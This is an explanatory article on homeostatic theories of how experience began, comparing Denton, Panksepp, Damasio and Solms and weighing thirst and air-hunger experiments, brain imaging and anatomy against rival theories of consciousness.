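# Did sentience begin with feelings of bodily need? Homeostatic theories of the origin of experience

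## What does it mean to say that feeling came first?

Homeostatic theories of the origin of experience, developed in neuroscience and philosophy, propose that animals' first experiences were feelings of bodily need, such as thirst, pain and hunger for air. In these theories, such feelings let an animal sense how well or badly its life was going. Sights, sounds and thoughts came later and, in some versions, still depend on those feelings. The main versions come from the physiologist Derek Denton, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, the neurologist Antonio Damasio and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms.

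Hunger for air is the easiest of these feelings to bring on deliberately. When a person holds a breath, oxygen in the arteries falls and carbon dioxide rises, but at first there is no urge to breathe. *The application of breath-holding in sports*, a 2025 review, calls this the "easy-going" phase. It ends at the first involuntary movement of the breathing muscles, and a "struggle" phase follows in which the urge grows until the person gives in. According to *Respiratory system responses to a maximal apnoea*, elite divers find roughly the first half of a maximal hold effortless, and their blood gases barely change during it, which may partly explain the early ease.

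*Prior oxygenation, but not chemoreflex responsiveness, determines breath‐hold duration during voluntary apnea* reports that untrained volunteers held their breath for an average of 54 seconds after breathing ordinary air, 40 seconds after about half an hour of air low in oxygen, and 90 seconds after five breaths of pure oxygen. During a breath-hold, the body protects its oxygen supply in two ways. The circulation sends more blood to the brain and less to organs that can do without it for a while, which people do not notice. They do feel the urge to breathe, and by the end it takes up almost all of their attention.

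Much other regulation goes unnoticed. When someone stands up, a reflex adjusts the heart rate and the tension of the blood vessels to steady the blood pressure. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, calls blood pressure the notorious case of regulation without consciousness. In Nautilus' *Why Your Biology Runs on Feelings*, Damasio gives the example of blood sugar, which insulin corrects without conscious help. So a body can keep a vital variable in range without feeling anything, and any theory that ties feeling to regulation has to explain why air hunger is felt.

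The felt urge to breathe also doesn't simply track blood gases. In an older experiment, Fowler let people who had reached their breaking point, when they could no longer hold their breath, breathe from a bag of stale air, low in oxygen and high in carbon dioxide. Their blood gases did not improve, yet their distress eased and they could hold their breath again, though for a shorter time with each round. *Large Lung Volumes Delay the Onset of the Physiological Breaking Point* reports that no fixed level of carbon dioxide ends a hold. One explanation, in *Physiology of nitrogen*, is that air hunger arises when a person's breathing seems to fall short of what the body requires. On this account, air hunger is still a signal about regulation, but it reflects whether the corrective act, breathing, is adequate as much as it reflects the state of the blood.

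### The terms

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, and this debate is mainly about experiences that feel good or bad. Affect is the family of states that feel this way: bodily needs, pains, pleasures and emotions. Their positive or negative character is their valence, and "felt valence" is valence that a creature experiences. The word "felt" matters because researchers use "affect" in two ways. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (Paul, Sher and colleagues, 2020) applies it to any valenced state in an animal, often one that goes with approach or withdrawal, and leaves open whether the animal feels it. Solms, by contrast, thinks an unfelt feeling is close to a contradiction in terms. In the wider sense, "affect came first" could be true of a creature that experienced nothing. The affect-first view is the stronger claim that *felt* affect was the earliest form of experience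 and that other forms depend on it.

Homeostasis is the process that keeps bodily variables such as temperature, water and oxygen within the range an organism can survive. Damasio and Carvalho (2013) say a homeostatic correction needs four things: a deviation or other trigger, a detector for it, a set of corrective actions, and a detector that registers when the correction is complete, so that the actions stop. A thermostat wired to a boiler has rough counterparts of all four, but Solms says thermostats are not conscious.

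Allostasis is regulation that acts ahead of a predicted disturbance instead of correcting it afterwards. For example, a frightened animal's heart races to supply its muscles with oxygen before the animal starts to run. Interoception is the nervous system's sensing of the body's internal state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical and subcortical mapping of the human allostatic–interoceptive system*, describe it as the brain's modelling of the body to support allostasis. Interoception does not require awareness. The reflex that steadies blood pressure, for example, depends on interoception but works without our noticing it.

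Damasio distinguishes emotions from feelings, although people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. He defines an emotion as a package of automatic bodily actions, usually in response to something outside the body. When someone sees a bear, their heart speeds up, their adrenal glands release adrenaline, their blood flow shifts and their face takes on a fearful expression. The feeling of fear is the experience of a body in that changed state. A drive is a similar package aimed at a basic need. When the blood becomes too concentrated, for example, the mouth dries and the kidneys hold back water. The feeling of thirst may follow, but it doesn't have to, because on Damasio and Carvalho's account the nervous system can map such changes without any experience of them. Damasio calls felt bodily states such as hunger, thirst, pain and well-being "homeostatic feelings".

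Denton uses the word "emotion" differently from Damasio. Denton, McKinley and colleagues (2008), in *The role of primordial emotions in the evolutionary origin of consciousness*, define a "primordial emotion" as the subjective side of an instinct that keeps the body in balance. It combines a specific sensation with a compelling urge to act, such as the sensation of suffocating and the urge to fight for breath. Denton's primordial emotions are therefore feelings in Damasio's sense, and largely the same feelings that Damasio describes.

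### Three claims under one slogan

"Feeling came first" can be a claim about history, about how present-day brains work, or about what experience is. Writers in this field often switch between these claims within a page, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The evolutionary claim is that feelings appeared before any other kind of experience. Denton and colleagues hold that consciousness began with primordial emotions, because these often signal a threat to an animal's existence. In *The neuroevolutionary sources of mind*, Panksepp inferred from the effects of electrical stimulation deep in the brain that the earliest forms of consciousness arose in the brainstem. Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, call homeostatic feelings the "inaugural" events of consciousness and hold that they arise from nerves and the rest of the body working together. None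 of these authors thinks that feeling came before bodily regulation. Damasio and Carvalho suspect that even neural maps of the body are older than feeling, since animals can use such maps to detect and correct an imbalance without any experience.

The dependence claim is that, in living animals, no other experience can occur without affect. Solms holds that needs become felt when an organism has to set priorities in situations it cannot predict. He bases his argument on the effects of brain damage. The smallest brainstem injuries that cause coma lie in or near the parabrachial nuclei, clusters of cells that receive signals from the body, whereas animals without a cortex remain awake and responsive. He concludes that the experience the cortex supports depends on the brainstem, whose own kind of experience can exist without the cortex.

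Solms also makes the stronger constitution claim, that experience fundamentally consists of affect. He writes that the experiencing subject "is constituted by affect", and that conscious perception is feeling extended onto an object, so that the animal feels like this *about that*.

The evolutionary claim could be true on its own. An ancestor might have felt only comfort and discomfort, and its descendants might later have acquired visual experience through separate circuits. Feeling would then have come first, as Denton claims, yet a descendant whose affective circuits failed might still see. In *Non-Experiential Evaluation*, Pober describes a creature at the start of such a history, which feels good or bad but does not consciously perceive the cause. The philosopher Walter Veit thinks experience began like this, because early mobile animals had to weigh food, danger and effort on a common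 scale. Pober replies that unfelt affect, or a system that learns from reward, could supply the scale just as well and with fewer resources. The evolutionary claim needs a reason why the scale had to be *felt*. Pober grants that felt affect may still have preceded conscious perception, and objects only to Veit's argument for it.

The dependence claim implies nothing about order. A human heart fails without oxygen from the lungs, but animals had hearts before any of them had lungs. Likewise, mammalian vision could depend on affective circuits today even if conscious vision is as old as affect or older. The injuries also show only that the cortex depends on arousal from the brainstem. The neuroscientist Christof Koch takes this to mean that the brainstem nuclei are "enablers", necessary for experience roughly as a power supply is necessary for a screen. To conclude that the cortex depends on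 affect, Solms needs the further premise that arousal is itself a feeling. He calls the pattern of injuries a double dissociation, but as described it is a one-way dependence. A double dissociation in the usual sense would require each kind of consciousness to survive the loss of the other, and nobody has shown cortical experience surviving the loss of brainstem arousal.

The constitution claim, that every experience is fundamentally affect, is the hardest to distinguish from the others because it implies that the first experience was affect too. But that experience need not have been only thirst or air hunger. It might have been the sight of an alarming shadow, which combines sensing and valuing. *Varieties of Subjectivity* (2022), by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, raises the possibility that such features are hard to separate. The claim also doesn't require all experience to depend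 on one set of affective circuits, because each sense could generate its own good or bad character locally. Conversely, affect could be both the oldest experience and a condition for all others even if the constitution claim is false, because the blueness of blue might not be made up of good or bad feelings.

Veit (2022) discusses Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that some living animals have evaluative experience without sensory experience, and others the reverse. A clear case of an animal that consciously perceived but felt nothing good or bad would refute the constitution claim and the general form of the dependence claim. The evolutionary claim could still be true if that animal's ancestors had feelings and lost them.

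### Where other theories start

Many theories of consciousness start from something other than bodily needs. Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi started from perception. As Denton and colleagues summarise their theory, consciousness emerged when brains could combine what an animal sees, hears and smells into a scene, roughly when mammals and birds arose from reptiles. Global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, starts from the sharing of information. Many specialised processes run unconsciously and in parallel, and a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. On this theory, air hunger is felt because the signal reaches planning, memory and speech at once, and a visual signal with the same reach would be just as conscious. Higher-order theories start from representations of one's own mental states, so a bodily signal becomes an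 experience only when the brain also represents itself as being in that state. Some defenders of higher-order theories accept that most animals probably have no experiences, as Paul and colleagues note, while others think a simple kind of self-representation is enough for experience. Supporters of any of these theories can agree that suffocation feels terrible, but they disagree with the affect-first view about whether such feelings have a special role in explaining why there is experience at all.

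### A short map of the anatomy

Researchers disagree less about the wiring than about what it means. According to a 2026 review of *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, its author, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, describes much the same loops between organs and brain as Damasio does, but does not mention feelings at that level.

Signals about the body's interior travel to the brain by two main routes. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart, lungs, gut and other organs. A second pathway, which runs through a thin layer of the spinal cord called lamina I, carries pain and temperature along with the levels of oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity in the tissues. Five structures along these routes matter most for the theories:

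- The nucleus of the solitary tract, low in the brainstem, receives the vagus and passes its signals upward.
- The parabrachial nuclei, higher in the brainstem, combine signals from both routes. Damasio and Carvalho count them, with the periaqueductal grey, as the lowest sites where the brain can assemble a map of the whole body.
- The periaqueductal grey surrounds a fluid-filled channel in the midbrain. Panksepp and Solms place much of the work of generating affect there.
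- The hypothalamus, just above the midbrain, helps to control hormones and the internal organs. In Solms's account it also contains detectors for needs such as hunger and thirst.
- The insula is a fold of the cerebral cortex. Its rear part receives bodily signals by way of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and passes them to its front part, which exchanges signals with other areas of the cortex.

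The brainstem centres connect with one another in both directions, and some lamina I fibres bypass them and reach the insula through the thalamus alone. Zhang and colleagues looked for the whole system in 90 people, using a 7-tesla scanner, which resolves small brainstem nuclei better than ordinary scanners do. They measured which regions rise and fall in activity together. Such correlations suggest that regions are connected, but do not show what, if anything, the person feels. The results matched more than 96 per cent of the connections that anatomists had traced in other animals. The few missing connections included those between the periaqueductal grey and the middle and rear insula, and between the hypothalamus and the parabrachial nuclei. Small deep structures give noisy signals, so a missing correlation there is only weak evidence of a missing connection.

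## Why would thirst and air hunger be the first experiences?

An animal that is short of water can respond in two ways. Its hormones can make the kidneys hold back water, which the animal doesn't notice. But the kidneys can't make water, so the animal eventually has to find some and drink it. Denton, who studied the physiology of salt and water before he wrote about consciousness, thought feeling plays a part in this second response. He and his colleagues argue that the body gets an animal to drink through a sensation that can take over its behaviour.

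The sensation in a primordial emotion barely intrudes on consciousness when the need is mild, but when the need is severe it becomes so "imperious" that the animal can hardly attend to anything else. The physiologist Robert Banzett and his colleagues described severe air hunger with the words "You feel you're going to die". The accompanying intention to act is specific to the need, so severe thirst makes an animal set on drinking, not on eating or mating.

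Denton's list of these states includes thirst, air hunger, hunger for food, pain, cravings for minerals such as salt, the need to urinate or defecate, the desire for sleep after long deprivation, the avoidance of overheating and chilling, and sexual arousal and orgasm. Sensors inside the body trigger most of them. Denton contrasts them with emotions such as fear, rage and affection, which usually start from something the animal sees, hears or smells. The list is broader than the theory, because an animal can ignore sexual arousal and survive. Denton and colleagues admit that any such classification is partly arbitrary.

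### Why a need might have to be felt

The evolutionary argument starts from the limits of reflexes. A reflex gives the same response each time, which may get an animal killed in a dangerous situation. An animal that can consciously assess its situation can choose among several responses. Denton's example is an animal drying out in the heat that walks to a distant water hole it remembers. Nothing in view prompts the walk, so something inside the animal must. Denton and colleagues hold that the sensation of thirst causes the intention to drink, which causes the search for water, and that natural selection therefore favoured animals that felt thirst. They allow that fish in salt water may drink by reflex alone.

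The water-hole example is awkward for a theory about the *first* experiences, because the animal has to remember the place and plan how to get there. A simpler case would suit the theory better, in which an unpleasant state keeps the animal moving until it drinks, even if it remembers nothing. A moving animal is more likely to find water than a resting one, so such a state would have been useful before animals had much cognition.

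But Pober's objection to Veit applies here too. An unfelt signal that lasted until the animal drank would also keep it moving, and Denton and colleagues don't show that such a signal would work less well. They say they are "dubious" of separating emotion from consciousness, as Damasio does when he suggests that emotion evolved first. They also say that thirst works only because it is conscious, which is the point they need to establish. Their argument gives a good reason for animals to have strong, specific and lasting drives, but a much weaker reason for those drives to be felt.

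### Scanning thirsty people

The imaging studies examined only which parts of the human brain change as thirst comes and goes. In *Neuroimaging of genesis and satiation of thirst and an interoceptor-driven theory*, Denton, Shade and colleagues (1999) made ten men thirsty by running a salt solution more than three times as salty as blood into a vein. They measured blood flow in the brain with positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer. They scanned the men as thirst developed, after the men had rinsed their mouths without swallowing, and 3, 14, 45 and 60 minutes after they had drunk as much water as they wanted.

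Rinsing lowered the thirst ratings by a third, and drinking returned them to their starting level. At maximum thirst, 13 sites were more active than before and 9 were less active. These sites were in the insula, the thalamus, the midbrain, the amygdala (a cluster of cells deep in the temporal lobe), the nearby parahippocampal gyrus, and the cingulate cortex (a long strip on the inner face of each hemisphere). Activity in the rear part of the cingulate cortex followed the thirst ratings most closely.

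The scan at three minutes matters most because the men no longer felt thirsty, even though the water was still in the gut and their blood was as salty as before. Any cells that detect salt should therefore still have been active. Some cingulate sites that had stayed active after the rinse became inactive after the drink, and Denton's team suggested that these sites may have an important role in the conscious feeling of thirst.

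In *Neural correlates of the emergence of consciousness of thirst*, Egan, Silk and colleagues (2003) then imaged the salt detectors and the cingulate cortex in the same scans. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen and shows finer detail than PET. When their volunteers drank, activity at the front of the cingulate cortex dropped steeply. Activity hardly changed around the salt detectors, which are in the front wall of the third ventricle, a fluid-filled chamber deep in the brain. Only four people had fMRI scans, but the result fits the physiology well. It separates the detection of a shortage from something else that stops when thirst does.

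It is less clear that activity in the cingulate cortex reflects the *feeling* of thirst. Denton and colleagues note that the release of antidiuretic hormone, which makes the kidneys save water, also stops as soon as an animal drinks. Nobody feels that hormone, so an abrupt stop is not a reliable sign of consciousness. Drinking also changes how much a person values water. In *From Thirst to Satiety*, Becker, Flaisch and colleagues (2017) gave thirsty people small portions of water until they had had enough. With each portion, the response to water in the mouth weakened in the middle of the cingulate cortex and in the right rear insula, and the volunteers rated the water as less pleasant. So the cingulate cortex might register how much a person values water at that moment. In ordinary life the feeling of thirst and the value of water rise and fall together, and these experiments did not separate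 them.

Ryan (2018), in *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*, reviews evidence that thirst switches off early because signals from the mouth, throat and upper gut let the brain estimate how much water is on its way. Brainstem centres, including the nucleus of the solitary tract and the parabrachial nuclei, then restrain drinking. Denton attributes this speed to the danger of predators at water holes, where a dehydrated grazing animal can replace 2 to 5 per cent of its body weight in a few minutes and leave before one comes. Thirst therefore resembles the air hunger in Fowler's experiment because it depends on both the bodily need and whether the animal is acting to meet it.

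### Scanning people who are short of breath

Air hunger is harder to study because researchers usually produce it by adding carbon dioxide to the air, and the gas widens blood vessels in the brain. In scans that rely on blood flow, this widening can look like brain activity. *Conditioned respiratory threat in the subdivisions of the human periaqueductal gray* reports that small doses of the gas raised the fMRI signal throughout the grey matter, including the periaqueductal grey.

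Brannan, Liotti and colleagues (2001), in *Neuroimaging of cerebral activations and deactivations associated with hypercapnia*, compared people breathing 8 per cent carbon dioxide with people breathing a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen. The midbrain, pons and hypothalamus responded strongly, as did the insula, the amygdala and parts of the cingulate cortex. Other parts of the cingulate cortex and the sides of the prefrontal cortex became less active, perhaps because extreme air hunger suppresses thinking. However, some of the difference between the two conditions may have come from the gas itself rather than the feeling of air hunger.

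A companion experiment dealt with this neatly. Liotti, Brannan and colleagues (2001), in *Brain responses associated with consciousness of breathlessness (air hunger)*, held the carbon dioxide in the breath of nine volunteers constant and changed only the equipment. The volunteers felt much more air hunger when they breathed through a face mask than through a mouthpiece. With the mask, activity was higher in the following regions:

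- the front and middle of the cingulate cortex
- the insula or the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beside it
- the amygdala and its surroundings
- two areas towards the back and side of the cortex, the lingual and middle temporal gyri
- the hypothalamus, the midbrain and the pulvinar, which is part of the thalamus

Liotti and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked for regions whose activity correlated with the volunteers' ratings of breathlessness. This analysis is only partly independent of the first, because the mask also raised the ratings, but it is better evidence about the feeling than a comparison between two gases.

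*Breathlessness in humans activates insular cortex (2000)* describes another way around the problem. The experimenters kept healthy volunteers' breathing below the level they wanted while holding the oxygen and carbon dioxide in their arteries steady. The volunteers felt severe air hunger, and PET showed activity in the insula. Denton and colleagues accept that the insula seems to dominate in this experiment. This is a mild difficulty for a theory that puts so much weight on the old lower parts of the brain, although PET often misses small brainstem nuclei and had also missed the salt detectors in the thirst studies.

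### From a present-day brain to the first feeling

Denton and his co-workers describe the regions in these scans as "phylogenetically ancient", meaning old in evolutionary terms, and take this as support for the idea that thirst and air hunger were the first experiences. That is a large inference, because a scan of an adult human shows what accompanies thirst now, not which experience came first, and an old region may have taken on new functions since it evolved.

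Strong responses in old brain regions aren't unique to bodily needs either. Denton and colleagues cite work by Damasio's group in which these regions also responded strongly when people relived episodes of sadness, anger, fear and happiness. If activity in old regions were a sign that a feeling evolved early, that would apply to fear as much as to thirst.

The cingulate cortex and the insula appear in nearly all these studies and are the best candidates for the source of the feeling itself. This fits Denton's theory that consciousness began when reflex systems in the brainstem and hypothalamus joined up with the expanding early forebrain, since he counts the cingulate cortex and the insula among the older parts of the cortex. But Solms and Panksepp hold that the brainstem can produce feeling by itself, so the same scans can't be used freely to support both views. Thirst also involves more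 than the older cortex. *Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks*, an fMRI study from 2022, traces a statistical path from the detectors to the intention to drink through three large networks, including one that connects the frontal and parietal lobes.

In *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects*, Panksepp (2007) points out that the coloured patches on a brain map usually represent changes of a few per cent, and that deep circuits overlap too closely for a scanner to separate. He preferred PET to fMRI for studying strong feelings because PET can capture a state that lasts for minutes, but he relied on electrical stimulation of the brain for evidence about causes. Denton and colleagues claim only that the human data are "consonant" with their theory, and say that researchers will probably have to scan other animals as the animals' needs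 change.

### Edelman's scene

Edelman thought experience began with the scene that a brain builds from its senses, and the basic step in building one is perceptual categorisation. Signals reach an animal from all sides at once, and most are unrelated to one another. The brain picks out objects and events that matter to the species, and treats things that differ in detail as the same kind of thing. Pigeons do this well. In experiments by the psychologist Richard Herrnstein, hungry pigeons learned to peck at photographs that contained a person, whether clothed or naked, old or young, facing the camera or half hidden by a tree. They were right about 80 per cent of the time.

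Edelman and Tononi proposed that consciousness needed more than categorising. It also needed new two-way connections between the areas at the back of the brain that categorise and areas further forward that store memories of reward and punishment. These connections let the animal see the present in the light of its past experience. Edelman called the result the "remembered present". An animal with only this kind of consciousness has no concept of the past, the future or itself.

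Denton and colleagues reply that Edelman's theory starts from the wrong end. It works from the top of the brain downwards and from the outside world inwards, but the most urgent thing an animal can detect is that its own body is failing. A suffocating animal is in danger whether or not it experiences a scene, and selection for noticing that danger would have been intense.

Thirst and air hunger are urgent, but that doesn't show they were the first experiences. Edelman's animals also had needs, and their brains stored what had been good or bad for them. He could say that those values guided behaviour without being felt until the brain could form a scene that included them. And Denton's thirsty animal, on its way to a water hole it remembers, seems very much like a creature with a remembered present. The two theories disagree about whether an animal with a pressing need but no scene would feel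 anything. Denton thinks it would, and Edelman is committed to saying it would not. Experiments on human volunteers can't settle this, because all human volunteers have brains that both register needs and form scenes.

In *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, Solms and Panksepp (2012) suggest that perceptual experience was itself affective at first, and that learning and the cortex later turned it into the detailed perception that people know. If so, an early animal might have sensed a looming shape simply as something bad. Solms and Panksepp infer this history mostly from how living brains are layered.

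### Panksepp's three kinds of affect

Panksepp agreed with Denton that affect came early, but he thought that Denton had run bodily drives and emotions together. Panksepp (2011), in *The basic emotional circuits of mammalian brains*, distinguishes three kinds of affect:

- **Homeostatic affects**, such as thirst and air hunger, start from detectors that monitor the inside of the body.
- **Sensory affects** are the pleasures and displeasures of taste, touch, smell and sound. Panksepp puts pain here, while Denton counts it as a primordial emotion.
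- **Emotional affects**, such as fear and rage, arise from the circuits that organise emotional behaviour, along with the changes in heartbeat and breathing that go with it.

Panksepp named seven emotional systems: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. He used capitals to distinguish the circuits from the everyday meanings of the words. SEEKING drives exploration, and PANIC/GRIEF produces the distress of a young animal separated from its mother. Panksepp therefore classed sexual desire as an emotion, whereas Denton classed it as a bodily need.

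Panksepp gave emotional systems the larger part because he thought that feeling comes from the circuits that produce action. In Denton's account, a sensor detects a shortage, a sensation follows, and the sensation causes the intention to act. In Panksepp's account, given in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (2011), the same circuit makes an animal flee and feel afraid. Such a circuit needs very little sensory input to begin with. A rat's FEAR system responds at first to little besides pain, sudden noises and the smell of a cat, and the rat has to learn to fear the *sight* of a cat. Once aroused, the system stays active after the trigger has gone. Panksepp also thought that bodily needs depend on emotional systems to produce behaviour. When an animal is short of food, need detectors act on neighbouring emotional systems, which make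 the animal get up and look for some.

He even proposed that an animal's first sense of itself was a map of its own possible movements, laid out in the midbrain and the region just above it. Denton and colleagues object that people with locked-in syndrome remain fully conscious, although an injury to the front of the pons has left them almost unable to move. Banzett and his colleagues also found that air hunger persists in people completely paralysed by a drug.

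Locked-in syndrome and drug-induced paralysis both show that a person can feel without moving, but neither quite counts against Panksepp's view. The injury in locked-in syndrome cuts the pathways that carry commands down to the muscles, and the drug acts further down, where nerves meet muscle. Panksepp's action circuits lie above both and go on working. Denton and colleagues mention in the same passage that destroying the grey matter around the midbrain's central channel, together with the nearby arousal pathways, causes coma. Panksepp placed the self in much the same region.

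Panksepp's own account of brain evolution partly supports Denton, however. Panksepp held that the brain's oldest functions remain low down and near the midline, with newer ones added further out. He described the core of the upper brainstem as three rings, with the need detectors in the middle, the emotional systems around them, and the systems for dealing with the outside world on the outside. By this rule, the detectors for hunger and thirst are older than emotional systems such as FEAR and SEEKING. Whether the *feeling* of thirst is also older depends on whether a detector can produce a feeling before there is a circuit to act on it. Denton would have trouble saying that it can, because he treats the intention to drink as half of what thirst is.

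## How could body and nerves together produce a feeling?

Denton and Panksepp disagreed about which circuits produce feeling, but both looked for them inside the brain. Damasio thinks the brain can't produce a feeling by itself. On his account, hunger or pain arises where nerve cells and the rest of the body act directly on one another, and the nerves that serve the internal organs are unusually open to this interaction. He and several colleagues have developed this mechanism in papers since 2013. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025) gives the most detailed version.

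### Nerves without insulation

An axon is the long, thin fibre that carries a nerve cell's signals. Many axons are wrapped in a fatty layer called myelin, which has small gaps. Signals travel faster in these axons because they jump from gap to gap. The myelin also keeps out chemicals and electrical currents from the surrounding tissue. Well-wrapped fibres, such as those that carry fine touch, conduct signals at roughly 14 to 60 metres per second, while fibres from the body's interior conduct them at about 1 to 8 metres per second.

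The vagus nerve is Damasio's main example. About 80 per cent of its fibres carry signals towards the brain, and the rest carry commands back to the organs. In mammals, about 80 per cent of vagal fibres also happen to lack myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, and the rest have only a little. Fibres in the pathway through lamina I of the spinal cord are bare or thinly insulated too. In the vagus, a single supporting cell often bundles several bare axons very close together.

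One mundane explanation is that myelin takes energy to make and maintain, and may be worth that energy only on thick fibres. Damasio doubts that this is the full explanation, because pain and the regulation of the body are urgent, so natural selection should have favoured speed. He suggests that myelin would interfere with sensing. A bare axon can have receptors and respond to chemicals along its whole length, so a few fibres can monitor a lot of tissue. That is a plausible advantage, but it would help an animal monitor its body whether or not the animal felt anything.

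### Signals outside the synapse

Nerve cells usually communicate at synapses, narrow junctions where one cell releases a chemical onto the next. Singer and Damasio describe other ways in which the body's chemistry, or a neighbouring nerve fibre, can influence the interoceptive system:

- **Volume transmission.** Cells release molecules into the surrounding fluid, and the molecules drift until they meet a receptor on an axon. Some travel only a tiny distance, while others go round the whole body in the blood. Electrical recordings have confirmed that several substances act on the vagus, including serotonin and ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Few researchers have studied these effects in detail.
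- **Ephaptic coupling.** An active axon produces an electrical field that can make its neighbours more or less likely to fire. Researchers have demonstrated this in tissue samples and in living brains, in places where fibres are bare or tightly packed. The vagus has both features, but Singer and Damasio write that further research must still confirm the effect in the interoceptive system.
- **Direct contact with the blood.** A tight layer of cells, the blood–brain barrier, keeps most substances in the blood away from the brain. A few small regions lack it. One of them, the area postrema, detects toxins and can trigger vomiting. Another, the subfornical organ, measures how salty the blood is.

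Singer and Damasio call much of this signalling "analogue" because it can vary smoothly in strength. An ordinary nerve impulse is all or nothing, like a digital bit. But a molecule that lands on a bare axon can shift the axon's voltage by too little to set off an impulse. That shift may travel along the axon and change how much chemical the axon releases at its far end. Singer and Damasio think that interoception relies mainly on these slow, graded signals, and that they give rise to a "feeling mind". They call vision, movement, reasoning and language the "modern mind", which relies on fast, discrete signals.

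The contrast is less sharp than these names suggest. Bare vagal fibres fire impulses too, and well-insulated fibres can convey a graded quantity by firing faster or slower. Singer and Damasio accept that some neurons probably use both methods. Vision is a harder case for them, because it starts with analogue signals: the eye's rods and cones respond to light with graded voltages and fire no impulses. Yet in Nautilus' *I Feel, Therefore I Am* (2022), an extract from one of his books, Damasio describes the visual system as having no conscious experience of its own. If he is right about vision, analogue signalling can't be enough to make a signal felt.

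### What comingling means

Damasio calls the result of all this contact "comingling". When someone looks at a tree, the tree stays outside the nervous system, and looking at it doesn't change it. When someone's stomach is empty, chemicals from the body alter the nerve fibres that carry signals from the stomach, and the brain sends back commands that change the stomach. The signal that reaches the brain is therefore a mixture, produced partly by nerves and partly by the tissue around them. Damasio and Damasio regard this mixing as the main feature responsible for homeostatic feelings.

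The whole nervous system lies inside the body it monitors. After a serious injury, it can produce pain and release chemicals that dull the pain, so it changes both the bodily state and the feeling. By contrast, seeing a landscape does not change the landscape. *Interoception and the origin of feelings* (2021) describes the body as the "object" of interoception and the central nervous system as the source of its "subject", and argues that the direct exchange between the two plausibly explains why feelings have a quality and belong to someone.

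Damasio concludes that there is "little distance between feelings and the things felt". Lundh (2025), in *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, a review of Damasio's 2021 book, takes this to mean that to feel tired is to be tired, and that nobody can be wrong about it. This is true of the feeling, but much less true of the body. Denton's volunteers lost their thirst before the water had changed their blood, and Fowler's felt relief when they breathed stale air. In both cases the feeling did not match the state of the blood, just as a perception can fail to match its object. Damasio could reply that the relevant bodily state includes swallowing or the movement of the lungs as well as the blood. That may be correct, but it makes the feeling depend on an estimate that the brain assembles from several sources, which is close to how most researchers describe perception.

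### From low blood sugar to hunger

A fall in blood sugar shows which parts of the mechanism physiologists have established and which parts Damasio has added.

1. **Blood sugar falls.** A person goes for a long run and then misses lunch. This step and the next two are established physiology.
2. **Detectors respond.** Sensors in the liver, the gut, the brain and elsewhere respond to glucose and to insulin, the hormone that lowers it.
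3. **Signals reach the brain.** Vagal fibres carry impulses to the nucleus of the solitary tract. Hormones in the blood also act directly on the regions that have no barrier.
4. **The surroundings alter the signals.** Molecules near the bare axons change how easily the axons fire. This is well supported as something that *can* happen in the vagus, but how much it contributes to hunger is uncertain. Neighbouring axons may also influence one another electrically, which is the unconfirmed part.
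5. **The brain maps the body.** The nucleus of the solitary tract keeps signals from different organs in an orderly arrangement and passes them to higher centres, including the parabrachial nuclei and the insula. Anatomists have traced these connections.
6. **Corrections begin.** The gut becomes more active, the mouth waters and the person starts looking for food. These responses are established too.
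7. **The person feels hungry.** Everyone agrees that this happens. Damasio's hypothesis is that it happens *because* of the mixing in step 4, together with the map in step 5.

In 2013 Damasio suggested how changes in individual cells might produce a person's feeling. A small disturbance affects few fibres and needs little or no correction. A larger one affects more fibres and triggers automatic corrections, and a major one affects so many that the person becomes conscious of it. To produce a single feeling, changes in many separate cells would have to synchronise, and he proposed that electrical coupling between the fibres might achieve this. His explanation rested largely on this coupling, which still needs confirmation.

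Another problem, specific to the proposal about numbers, is that the size of a disturbance doesn't seem to determine which bodily variables are felt, though it probably affects how strong a feeling is. A person can have dangerously high blood pressure for years and notice nothing. And some feelings occur without any large disturbance, such as the faint background sense of breathing and of body temperature, which Damasio and Damasio count among the homeostatic feelings.

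Infection suits the theory better. Singer and Damasio describe the feeling of being ill as continuous, diffuse and graded: energy drops, temperature rises, discomfort spreads through the body, and the state lasts until the infection clears. Slow chemical signals that reach many nerve fibres at once would have these properties. Singer and Damasio's claim that a greater infection feels worse is too simple, because a bad cold can feel worse than the early stage of something much more serious. But the match between the signals and the experience could explain why illness feels vague and spread throughout the body, while a pinprick feels sharp and local. This explanation assumes that illness is felt and addresses only what the feeling is like.

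### Why feeling, and not just better regulation?

The body uses the same mechanisms for much regulation that nobody feels. Vagal fibres carry signals from stretch sensors in the heart and blood vessels to the nucleus of the solitary tract, which also receives signals from the gut, yet people don't feel their blood pressure. The subfornical organ measures salt in the blood and prompts the hypothalamus to adjust kidney function, also without any feeling. The median eminence, where the brain exchanges hormones with the blood, also lacks a blood-brain barrier.

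Close contact between blood and nerve cells does not seem to be enough to produce thirst. The salt detectors that stayed active in Egan's experiment lie in a region exposed to the blood. That contact was presumably as close after the drink as before it, yet the thirst went away.

Damasio can answer that feeling requires both contact between body and nerves and a map of the body in the brain. This is why he denies feeling to bacteria and plants, even though their sensing is intimately connected with their chemistry. But he also suspects that such maps are older than feeling, and signals about blood pressure both travel through bare fibres and enter a map. If contact and mapping can both be present without a feeling, something else has to make the difference. In 2013 Damasio mentioned intensity and wakefulness as likely conditions. Both are reasonable suggestions, but they apply equally to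 sights and sounds, so they give no special role to the comingling of body and nerves.

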